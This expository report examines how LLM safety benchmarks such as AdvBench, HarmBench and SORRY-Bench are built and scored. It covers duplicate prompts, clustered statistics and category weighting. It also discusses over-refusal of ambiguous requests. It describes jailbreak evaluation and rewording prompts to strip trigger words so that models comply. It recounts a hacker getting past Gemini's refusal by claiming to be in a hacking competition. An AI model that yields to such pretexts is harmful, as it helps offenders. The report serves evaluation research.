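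A much larger collection shows how far incident records can differ from expert opinion. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead that project, compared a ranking by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 incidents. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so it may have been no better than chance.

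Prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into what a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop many attempts before they become incidents. The experts ranked two newer threats, one to systems with lasting memory and one to systems with tools, fourth and seventh. Both came sixteenth in the incident data, which had almost no cases of either. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the incident data, partly because one of the databases collects AI controversies of every kind. A benchmark built from past incidents would have been slow to include the newer threats, and one built from the experts' list might have given misinformation little space.

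### What a group of benchmarks has to show

Benchmark builders can fairly argue that no single benchmark needs to cover everything. HarmBench was never meant to test Swahili, and several narrow tests may each cover their own area better than one enormous test could. But the narrow tests have to cover each other's gaps, which is hard to check when two thirds of them don't state what they leave out. Gaps also remain if new benchmarks keep covering the same part of the attack matrix, as AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT do. To be combined, the results have to come from the same version of the model, under compatible rules for counting success.

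The group must also cover combinations of features. Suppose four benchmarks all start from plain English requests about fraud, sent as single messages. One benchmark varies the topic, one the language, one the attack and one the setting. Between them they include all 12 topics, 10 languages, 6 attack types and 3 settings, yet they fill only

$$1+11+9+5+2=28$$

of the 2,160 cells, or 1.3%. Those 28 would be enough if the features acted independently, so that switching to Swahili, for example, changed the odds of compliance by the same factor whatever the attack. The results from African languages give reason to doubt this, since the single-message attacks stopped working and the longer ones didn't. Akinode and colleagues likewise found that mixing English into African-language requests raised compliance for some pairs of model and language and lowered it for others.

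A narrower claim needs far fewer cells. For example, the bank whose policy forbids help with scam messages, malware and nerve agents might have a chatbot that answers single messages in English and Hausa and has no tools. Three topics, two languages and six attack types make 36 cells. The bank could take sixty requests, ten for each topic in each language, and run each one through all six attacks to get ten prompts in every cell. Thirty of the requests would have to be in Hausa, and the audit found fewer than half that many written in the language.

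## Near-duplicates and the effective size of a dataset

Near-duplicates are prompts that ask for the same thing in almost the same words. Ten of the bank's sixty requests would be about scam messages in English. If eight of them asked for the same lottery letter with a different prize, the bank would have tested about three distinct requests, though its results listed ten.

AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counts 24 prompts about making a bomb among the benchmark's 500. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so the 24 replies provide little more information than the first few. The repetition is unsurprising because a language model wrote most of AdvBench by imitating 50 examples. Some papers, including *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via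 Semantic Smoothing* (2024), test on only 50 distinct AdvBench prompts to avoid this repetition.

### How programs find near-duplicates

A set of 520 prompts contains 134,940 pairs, far too many to compare by hand. Researchers usually turn each prompt into a vector with an embedding model, as in the studies of harm categories, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, this is

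$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers choose a similarity threshold, treat every pair of prompts above it as a match, group the matches, and usually keep one prompt from each group.

The share of prompts counted as near-duplicates depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When Golchin and Wetter set it at 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts matched at least one other prompt. The share fell to just over 45% at 0.95 and just over 11% at 0.99. Of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which come without added documents or images, 16% had a match at 0.85, but Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 at 0.90.

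No threshold is right for every kind of text, so Golchin and Wetter used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a baseline. They drew random subsets of the same size as each safety dataset, because a larger set gives every item more chances of a match. At a threshold of 0.85, just over 6% of the mathematics problems had a match, compared with about 89% of AdvBench's prompts. In the smaller comparison, 3.5% of the mathematics problems had a match, compared with 16% of HarmBench's prompts. Golchin and Wetter attribute much of the repetition to stock incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught".

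The comparison shows that AdvBench's texts are unusually alike, but the mathematics problems may still not be independent tests, since two problems about different people buying different fruit can require the same sum.

Other methods compare spelling instead of meaning. One, used in the paper that counted the bomb prompts, measures how well two texts compress together. If the second text repeats the first, adding it barely increases the size of the compressed file. These methods catch copied wording but can miss a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues found no exact matches between their pool of harmful requests and 8,688 prompts from other datasets, but a comparison of embeddings revealed 47 close matches.

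The rule for removing matches also affects how many prompts remain. Suppose prompt A matches B, and B matches C, but the similarity between A and C is just below the threshold. A program that keeps one prompt per linked group keeps one of the three. A program that goes through the list and drops a prompt only if it matches one already kept will keep A and C if it starts with A, but only B if it starts with B.

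Summary figures can also make near-duplication look rarer than it is. If a dataset consisted of 58 requests, each in nine versions, every prompt would have eight near-duplicates, but matching pairs would make up only 1.5% of all pairs. Wang and colleagues report that 0.019% of the pairs in their cleaned pool of 875 requests had a similarity above 0.80, which is about 70 pairs.

### Four counts of AdvBench

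Researchers have published very different figures for how much of AdvBench is distinct.

| Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Distinct harmful behaviours, found partly by hand and partly by program | 58 |
| Golchin and Wetter | Prompts with no match at 0.85 | About 11%, or 57 |
| Golchin and Wetter | Prompts left at 0.90, with one kept per group | 207 |
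| Wang and colleagues | Prompts left after removing matches at 0.85 from a larger pool | 360 |

The 58 and the 57 are close by coincidence and don't confirm each other. Mazeika and colleagues counted each behaviour once, however many prompts asked for it, so their 58 includes bomb-making. Golchin and Wetter counted only the prompts that resemble no other, so their 57 excludes any bomb prompt with a close match.

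Their figure of 207 is higher than 58 because a threshold of 0.90 joins only prompts with very similar wording. A human reader would count two requests for bomb instructions as one behaviour even if they were worded quite differently, but the program could keep both.

Wang and colleagues kept 360 prompts, which is harder to explain. They used the same embedding model as Golchin and Wetter, with a lower threshold than the one that left 207 prompts, so they should have removed more. They also looked for matches with HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which could only add removals. If 57 prompts have no match and the other 463 belong to groups of at least two, keeping one per group leaves at most 57 + 231 = 288 prompts. Wang and colleagues must therefore have used a different removal rule or processed the texts differently. They also kept all 200 HarmBench requests, although Golchin and Wetter had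 found matches for 16% of those at the same threshold.

The count of 58 is the most useful of these figures for judging how many kinds of harmful act AdvBench covers, because it depends on what the prompts ask for and not only on how they are worded. But none of the figures is the true size of AdvBench. How much statistical information the 520 prompts provide is a separate question that depends on how a model responds to them.

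### How duplicates reduce precision

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ near-duplicates. Each outcome is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it doesn't, and has variance $\sigma^2$. Outcomes in the same group have correlation $r$, and outcomes in different groups are assumed to be independent. If $r=0$, the outcome for one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome for another in its group, while if $r=1$, the model either complies with every prompt in a group or refuses them all.

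The variance of the failure rate is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances. Each prompt also has $m-1$ partners in its group, and each partner adds a covariance of $r\sigma^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it for polls that interview people in clusters, such as several members of one household. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide the same precision.

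AdvBench's 520 prompts cover 58 behaviours, an average of about nine prompts per behaviour. If $r$ is 0.8, the design effect is about 7.4 and the effective sample size is about 70. The table shows the results for other values of $r$, for a model that complies with 10% of the prompts.

| Assumed correlation $r$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 520 | ±2.6 points |
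| 0.1 | 1.8 | 289 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 153 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 104 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 70 | ±7.0 points |
| 1 | 9.0 | 58 | ±7.7 points |

These margins describe sampling error only if the behaviours were drawn at random from a wider population, and AdvBench's weren't. They still show how much the usual formula overstates the score's precision.

More prompts about the same behaviours would hardly help. As the number of prompts per behaviour grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of behaviours divided by $r$. With 58 behaviours and $r=0.8$, that limit is 72.5, so even a million more variations would add the equivalent of two or three independent prompts. Prompts about new behaviours would add much more.

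The value of 0.8 is an assumption. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety prompts with an illustrative correlation of 0.1. With groups of 25 prompts, that lower correlation still reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the actual number of prompts.

Some measured values come from tests of other skills. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each question as a group made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's random variation, 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between outcomes in the same group. Near-copies in one language probably produce more similar outcomes than translations do, so the correlation for AdvBench is plausibly higher, but how much higher is unclear.

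Similar wording alone doesn't determine $r$. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures the similarity of texts separately from the similarity of models' results on them, because each can reveal overlap that the other misses. A request for a guide to committing identity theft may resemble a request for a guide to preventing it, but a sensible model would treat them differently. Two requests with no words in common could produce the same outcome from every model.

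### Standard errors clustered by group

Testers who have the individual results don't need to guess $r$. They can calculate a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends whenever questions come in related groups. In a slightly simplified form, it is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

where $g$ runs over the groups and $\bar y$ is the overall failure rate. The calculation adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If outcomes in a group are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all the prompts in a group fail together, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

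Miller extends the method to comparisons by replacing each outcome with the difference between two models' outcomes on the same prompt. Suppose two models behave identically on 500 AdvBench prompts, except that one answers all 24 bomb prompts and the other refuses them. Their failure rates differ by 4.8 percentage points. If the other 476 prompts divide evenly among 57 behaviours, the clustered calculation puts that difference only about one standard error from zero, because the models differ on just one of the 58 behaviours. Treating the prompts as independent would put it five standard errors from zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence that one model is safer in general.

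Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50. AdvBench, with 58 behaviours, barely meets that minimum, and a single harm category usually wouldn't. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate, varying around an overall rate. Kaur likewise recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, and warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for a binomial interval, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

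### The 200 queries in FUSE

Few safety papers check their own prompts for duplicates, but *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, does. Jin, Zhang and colleagues sent 200 open-ended questions about chemistry and biology to 12 commercial models. To find duplicates, they split each question into overlapping eight-character strings and divided the number of strings that two questions share by the number that appear in either.

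All the duplicates came from one source, a collection of questions about laboratory protocols. Its 66 questions formed 28 groups, the three largest with 12, 9 and 7 versions. The other 134 questions had no close match, so Jin and colleagues count 162 distinct questions. They conclude that intervals computed as if all 200 questions were independent are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}=1.11$.

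That correction may be too small. The 162 is the right sample size for a score that counts each group once, but an ordinary average gives the group of 12 twelve times the weight of an unrepeated question. If outcomes within every group always agreed, the effective sample size of the ordinary average would be

$$\frac{n^2}{\sum_g m_g^2}=\frac{200^2}{486}\approx 82$$

where $m_g$ is the size of group $g$. The intervals would then be too narrow by a factor of about 1.56. The smaller factor of 1.11 would be correct only if $r$ were about 0.16.

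The estimate of 70 for AdvBench has the same problem because it uses the average group size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the average a reasonable approximation when groups are unequal, but a few very large groups can make it misleading. AdvBench has at least 24 prompts on bombs, so its groups are far from equal and its effective sample size at $r=0.8$ is probably below 70.

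### Extra weight for repeated requests

Duplicates can also change the failure rate itself. AdvBench has 24 bomb prompts among its 500, so a model that failed only on those would have a failure rate of 4.8%. If each of the 58 behaviours counted once, its rate would be 1.7%. Repetition can also make a model look safer. A model that failed only on five behaviours that have one prompt each would have a failure rate of 1% instead of 8.6%.

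Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer than they are. This is true when models easily refuse the repeated requests, as may often be the case in AdvBench. They add that the problem can be worse when researchers test on a small part of a dataset, because one repeated request may dominate the sample. For example, a random sample of 50 of AdvBench's 500 prompts has about an 8% chance of including at least five about bombs.

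The results from FUSE moved in the opposite direction. When Jin and colleagues count each group of near-duplicates once, the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.5 refused or left unanswered rises from 23.0% to 28.4%, and the share for GPT-5.4 rises from 11.0% to 13.6%. They nevertheless state that duplication doesn't shift the average "in expectation", which would be true if models refused the repeated questions as often as the rest.

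Claude Opus 4.5 refused 46 questions both with and without the duplicates (23.0% of 200 and 28.4% of 162), so it must have answered every question that had a duplicate. The repeated laboratory questions lowered its apparent refusal rate, and a wider margin of error around 23.0% would not have corrected this.

Counting each group of near-duplicates once can also be wrong. If many users of a chatbot ask about bombs, bomb requests may deserve extra weight in a score meant to describe those users. But the tester should choose that weight for a reason, and AdvBench contains 24 bomb prompts because the language model that generated them produced repetitive output.

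### Paraphrases with a purpose

Some researchers repeat requests deliberately to test whether a small change in wording changes the answer. SORRY-Bench rewords each request in 20 ways for this purpose, so keeping only one of the 20 would defeat it. Mazeika and colleagues agree that different phrasings can be highly informative, but they treat rewording as a possible part of an attack and include only distinct behaviours in their benchmark.

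Deliberate paraphrases are not a problem if the tester groups the results by request. The tester calculates the share of each request's versions that the model complied with, averages those shares, and bases the standard error on the variation between requests. Without this grouping, the tester would be treating SORRY-Bench's 8,800 reworded prompts as independent tests. If the outcomes for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be only about 840.

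The tester should separately report how consistently a model responds to different versions of the same request, because an average can hide this. A model that complies with two of the 20 versions of every request has the same 10% average failure rate as a model that complies with all 20 versions of a tenth of the requests and refuses everything else. A persistent user could get help from the first model with any request by rewording it, but from the second with only one request in ten.

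The same reasoning applies when a tester sends one prompt several times. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 replies in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a reply. The share of replies that were harmful can't be calculated, because Anthropic reported only the number of prompts. For one of the four, about half the replies were bad.

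### Prompts shared between benchmarks

Duplicates also occur across datasets because many builders reused older requests, so agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks. Some researchers remove the overlap before using one dataset to check another. Golchin and Wetter left out 25 StrongREJECT prompts that came directly from AdvBench. Wang and colleagues dropped 45 of the 100 harmful requests in Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench because those requests came from sources already in their own pool. To combine full benchmarks instead, researchers could group matching prompts across all of them and calculate one clustered standard error.

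Removing copies doesn't make two datasets independent. Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as samples from a "narrow, partially redundant region" of possible attacks. Kaur's own measurements are less clear-cut, because the two datasets are about as far from each other as from ordinary chatbot conversations. Their history is better evidence of a connection, since Mazeika and colleagues modelled many of HarmBench's requests on older sets such as AdvBench.

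## How benchmark wording differs from real requests

Many of AdvBench's near-duplicates share stock phrases such as "without getting caught", and these phrases may make the requests easier to refuse. Similarly, a mail filter that blocks every message containing the word "lottery" would do very well on a test set of lottery scams but still let through a scam about an undelivered parcel. Its score would overstate how well it detects fraud, because the filter only checks for one word.

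If a model refuses mainly because of vocabulary, its failure rate will be low on a refusal benchmark but could be much higher on requests that have the same aims and milder language. This is a case of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Adding topics or removing duplicates wouldn't reveal the problem if every request used the same kind of vocabulary.

### Trigger words in AdvBench and HarmBench

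Trigger words are expressions that openly mark a request as harmful. Golchin and Wetter call them "triggering cues" and include both expressions that are alarming in themselves, such as "steal" and "commit identity theft", and expressions that become alarming in context. "Step-by-step" is harmless in a question about baking bread but not in one about explosives. The words in "without getting caught" are ordinary, but together they show a wish to escape punishment.

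For their audit, Golchin and Wetter pooled AdvBench with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. They left out filler words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create", then charted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Trigger words are prominent in all three charts. For example, "steal" appears in both "steal sensitive information" and "steal personal information".

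The audit is better evidence about AdvBench than about HarmBench, because AdvBench supplies 520 of the 720 requests and its near-duplicates make their shared phrases rank higher in the charts. The charts also leave out neutral verbs, which makes the alarming words look more prominent, and they don't show what share of the requests contain a trigger word. Golchin and Wetter didn't chart real harmful requests for comparison, so the audit can't establish by itself that the wording is unrealistic.

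Golchin and Wetter's test on ten models is stronger evidence. When they removed trigger words but kept the aim of each request, the models complied with an average of 87.54% of AdvBench's requests, up from 3.86% for the original wording. For HarmBench, the average was 79.10%, compared with 10.55% before the change.

### What the rise in compliance means

The rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of trigger words. A better experiment would change only those words. It could also include harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If a model refused those questions, vocabulary would be the likely reason.

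The comparison also depends on the rewritten requests still seeking the same harmful help. Golchin and Wetter relied on their judge for this, a language model instructed to rate a reply as safer if it didn't serve the original aim. The same model had rewritten the requests, and the paper doesn't report any separate check of them by people. Three experts did grade 100 of the replies, and the judge's safety ratings matched their majority 90% of the time. But if the experts, like the judge, rated nearly nine in ten replies unsafe, calling every reply unsafe would have matched them almost as often.

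An unsafe reply may still be useless to a criminal. Golchin and Wetter therefore had the judge rate separately whether someone could apply the details in the real world, and they counted only replies that were both unsafe and practical. On average, the judge rated at least 98% of the unsafe replies practical, so the second condition excluded very few. But pairs of experts agreed on practicality only 77.33% of the time, which means one of the three dissented on 34 of the 100 replies. Golchin and Wetter don't report testing the advice or comparing it with what a search engine would return, so their figures don't measure how much the replies would help an offender.

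Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The judge disagreed with the experts on 10% of replies for safety and 6% for practicality. Even if the judge had wrongly counted every one of those replies as a success, compliance on the rewritten AdvBench requests would still be above 70%.

It is less clear that a model should have refused every rewritten request, because trigger words are often evidence of what someone wants. A careful locksmith would turn away a customer whose remarks revealed a plan to burgle a neighbour, but might well teach the same lesson if the customer hadn't mentioned the plan. Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend more on trigger words than on malicious intent, but removing the words also removed much of the evidence of intent.

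The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a low failure rate on openly incriminating requests is a poor guide to how a model handles requests with similar aims but different wording. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) likewise concludes that many safety evaluations mainly test requests that look obviously harmful.

### How people word harmful requests

Golchin and Wetter assume that even minimally capable offenders rarely use such overt language, but they don't test this against chat logs, which contain many plain requests. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 10,166 opening messages sent to the Vicuna demo in March and April 2023. They classed 7.10% of the messages as toxic. These included jailbreak attempts, which tried to trick the model and made up 1.75% of all messages, so about three in four toxic messages didn't attempt a jailbreak.

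These messages were still hard for filters to detect. OpenAI's moderation filter caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in the test, and Perspective caught 2.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low rates to the difference between social media, where people post their views, and chatbots, where they ask questions and give instructions. A user can make a harmful request openly without using the words that a filter flags.

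Toxic messages are an imperfect stand-in for harmful requests, because the label also covers insults and sexual material. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced that collection of logs, reports that 88.51% of the toxic user messages were sexual. Requests about crime are a small part of such data, though they can be just as direct. *MinorBench* (2025) describes nearly 27,000 prompts to classroom chatbots, including students' questions about pickpocketing a teacher and building a bomb.

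In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified 14,727 prompts about digital security and privacy in WildChat and read 450 of them, 50 from each of nine categories. They classed 31 (6.9%) as harmful or offensive. One user wanted to gather information about a contact "without them knowing", which is close to AdvBench's stock phrase. Another asked how to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled. Some users gave a respectable reason. For example, one wanted to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) "for educational purposes".

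Kim and colleagues sampled the same number of prompts from each category, whatever its size, so the 6.9% is not the rate in WildChat. They had also removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts with known jailbreak openings. Their sample therefore probably lacks some of the bluntest requests and some of the most heavily disguised ones.

People who do use jailbreaks often copy them. Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts circulating online, and one template appears 408 times from 56 users. This doesn't fit Golchin and Wetter's description of real attacks as carefully crafted and unlike everyday prompts. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied 2.2 million logged conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary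 chats. But they counted any conversation as an attempt if a program gave the user's messages a high toxicity score. This measure includes people who were merely rude and misses anyone who asked politely for something dangerous, so the study can't show how often offenders hide their aims.

Professional attackers seem to adapt their wording when a plain request fails. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful information, and kept using the same excuse for other tasks. An Iranian group posed as students working on a final project or a paper. A benchmark that sent only the China-linked hacker's first request would have recorded a success for Gemini, even though the hacker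 later got help.

Google's report describes cases but gives no rates, so it can't show how common such excuses are. Earlier findings from Google suggest that many attackers made less effort. Fortune (2025) reports that state-backed groups used Gemini largely for research and tried to get around its safeguards in fewer cases. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, those who tried mostly rephrased or repeated their prompts, without success. Golchin and Wetter's assumption therefore fits some trained attackers but not the students or many of the visitors to public chatbots. The most careful offenders may not appear in any of these records.

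### Requests whose purpose is unclear

Google's investigators say the hacker's prompts would have been harmless if a real competitor had sent them. This points to a second gap between benchmark wording and real requests. Many real requests don't reveal whether the user means harm, because the same task can have different purposes.

| Purpose | Request | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How can I find old classmates' addresses for a school reunion? | Full help, with advice on asking for consent |
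| Unclear | How can I find out where someone lives now? | Limited help, such as ways to pass on a message |
| Harmful | How can I find my ex-wife, who has a court order against me? | Refusal |

The middle request has no trigger words to remove. Always refusing it would fail people trying to deliver a legal notice or return a lost wallet, but always answering it in full would sometimes help a stalker. In Kim and colleagues' sample of 450, requests for help with defence outnumbered harmful ones by 53 to 31. They also found that attackers and defenders could ask similar questions.

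*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this directly. It has 115 sets of seven prompts. Each set contains a harmless, an unclear and a harmful version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the unclear version. The task and level of detail stay the same within a set, since a model might otherwise refuse the harmful requests more often simply because they were more technical.

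They scored each reply as safe ($S=1$) or unsafe ($S=0$) and summarised the results in two ways. For $N$ sets and the three purposes $t$,

$$\text{mean safety}=\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}S_i^t \qquad \text{triplet safety}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t}S_i^t$$

Mean safety is the share of all replies that are safe, while triplet safety is the share of sets in which all three replies are safe. Suppose two models each give 30 unsafe replies across 100 sets (300 replies), so both have 90% mean safety. If the first model's unsafe replies come in pairs, they affect 15 sets and its triplet safety is 85%. If the second model's are spread over 30 sets, its triplet safety is 70%. Among real models, Uppaal and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

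Small changes in the wording of the unclear prompts often changed whether replies were safe. The kind of help requested also mattered. Models were most consistently safe when a prompt asked for a plan or procedure, and less so when it asked for an explanation or for help with something that had gone wrong. AdvBench's many demands for tutorials and step-by-step instructions are the type of request that models handled best.

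These results are somewhat uncertain because the prompts may not be realistic and the grading may not be reliable. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the replies. Both models were among the 20 tested. Human annotators thought that 92.8% of the prompts sounded human, but finding similar prompts in a log of real requests would be stronger evidence of realism.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

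In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is the wrong goal for unclear requests. They give two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both ask for the same information, but one sounds like an engineering problem and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

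They propose judging instead whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A model might then give a broad overview of how car thieves work but withhold instructions. In training, they multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly dangerous reply gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets a low score. The user's stated purpose still matters. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

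Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. A language model sorted the prompts into harmless, unclear and harmful. The model trained to judge its answers was safer on unclear prompts, while the two were similarly safe on harmful ones, so a benchmark made up only of unmistakably harmful requests would have missed the improvement. However, the language model labelled some arguably unclear prompts as harmful, and OpenAI was evaluating its own method.

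Existing benchmarks contain few unclear requests partly because their builders avoided them. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports that HarmBench's makers filtered out behaviours with plausible harmless uses, and that SORRY-Bench's collectors looked for clear unsafe intent. Leaving out unclear requests makes grading easier, because every refusal can then count as a pass.

### What plainly worded requests can still show

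Models still sometimes help with openly criminal requests, where an unclear purpose cannot excuse the failure. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 16 models 200 harmful prompts, 132 from SORRY-Bench and 68 from the chat logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, for a total of 21%. Some of the models were old, and SORRY-Bench includes requests for advice that many companies allow, so the 21% does not measure how often current models help criminals.

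Plain requests also represent some real users, including the students who asked a classroom chatbot about building a bomb. A developer can rerun these requests after each update to check that the model still refuses them. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, something has probably gone wrong with the safety training or the filters. A steady 1% is less informative, because a model could maintain that rate by recognising the requests' vocabulary.

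## Combining many kinds of request into one score

An overall failure rate of 1% doesn't show which requests the model complied with. The failures could be spread over every category of harm or lie in a single one. The overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates:

$$F=\sum_h w_h f_h,\qquad w_h=\frac{n_h}{n}$$

Here $f_h$ is the model's failure rate in category $h$, and $n_h$ is the number of the benchmark's $n$ requests in that category. The builders set the weights when they decide how many requests to include in each category, even if they don't intend to.

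Suppose two models receive requests about hate, cybercrime and self-harm. The last three columns give their overall failure rates on benchmarks that mix the three topics in different proportions.

| Model | Hate | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Equal weights | 70/20/10 | 10/80/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 1% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 1% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |

The models tie when the topics have equal weight. Model A looks much safer on a benchmark that is 70% hate, and model B looks much safer on one that is 80% cybercrime. The gap between them is

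$$F_A-F_B=9\,(w_{\text{cybercrime}}-w_{\text{hate}})$$

percentage points, so A wins whenever the benchmark has more requests about hate than about cybercrime. Self-harm affects both scores but not the gap, because the models are equally good at it. If one model failed less often than the other in every category, no choice of weights could put it second. A reader who has the category rates can therefore check whether the weights matter before arguing about them.

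Real models also decline some kinds of harmful request much more often than others. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17% of requests for defamation and 92% of those about violent crimes. Claude Opus 4.6 declined every request in several of the most serious categories but only 50% of those about weapons of mass harm. The 50% figure is based on at most ten requests and excludes any that the provider's own filter blocked.

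HarmBench gives copyright the most weight, at 25% (100 of the 398 requests in the version that Stewart and colleagues analysed). Cybercrime has 17%, chemical and biological harm 14%, and harassment 6%. SORRY-Bench gives each of its 44 categories the same weight. Researchers who test on an existing benchmark usually keep its weights too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on attacking models to find their weaknesses. Of these, 53 reuse an existing harm taxonomy and only four propose their own, so probably few of the researchers chose the weights themselves.

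### When the mix would not affect the ranking

If a single attribute, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, produced all of a model's answers, the mix of requests would change the scores but not the order of the models. Item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions, explains why. In its standard form, the chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ (here, by refusing the request) is

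$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's level of the attribute and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, $a_j$, controls how sharply the chance of passing rises with $\theta$.

A model with $\theta=2$ passes an easy item ($a=1$, $b=-1$) 95% of the time and a hard one ($a=1$, $b=2$) 50% of the time. A model with $\theta=1$ passes them 88% and 27% of the time. The first model is ahead on both items, so it is ahead under any weights. The same holds for any number of items with positive discrimination. A tester would still need enough items of suitable difficulty, since items that every model passes can't separate the models.

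Models A and B don't fit this pattern, because A's $\theta$ would have to be higher than B's to explain their results on hate but lower to explain their results on cybercrime. Researchers can test whether real models behave this way by calculating one version with a single $\theta$ per model and another with several, then checking which better predicts answers left out of the calculation.

### An audit of HarmBench

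Stewart and colleagues ran this test on the 81 models in the HELM Safety leaderboard. Four of its five datasets seemed to measure refusal of harmful requests. Three of these (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest) were saturated and had too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, which has 199 plain requests, 99 "contextual" requests that come with a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

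They hid a random fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared the predictions with the hidden results. They did this five times. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower is better. Always predicting HarmBench's average pass rate of 67% would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss $L$ into a typical probability, $e^{-L}$.

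| Statistical model | Values of θ per language model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Same discrimination for every item | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Standard form plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Separate θ for plain, contextual and copyright requests | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Separate θ for each of HarmBench's seven harm categories | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

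The 0.470 makes the case against a single attribute look stronger than it is. The standard form includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit at least as well. Yet it did worse even on the results used for fitting, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The model with three attributes did better in all five rounds, and seven attributes improved on it only slightly.

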